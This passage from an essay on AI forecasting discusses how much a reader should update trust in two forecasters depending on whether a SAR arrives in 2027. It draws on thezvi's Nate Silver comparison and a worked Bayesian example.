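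The 2027 forecasts will soon provide a more relevant test, but one year's result can't be conclusive. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that if 2027 passes without transformative AI, some people will say that everyone who took the possibility seriously has been discredited. He compares those who took it seriously to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If she had won, thezvi thinks Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

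How much an outcome should change a reader's trust in a forecaster depends on the probabilities that forecasters gave it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027, another gives 5%, and a reader trusts them equally. If no SAR arrives, the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, because the first gave that outcome a 40% chance and the second gave it 95%. If one does arrive, trust in the first should rise to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. This calculation assumes that nobody slows development enough to delay a SAR. If somebody did, a year without one would be much weaker evidence against the first forecaster.
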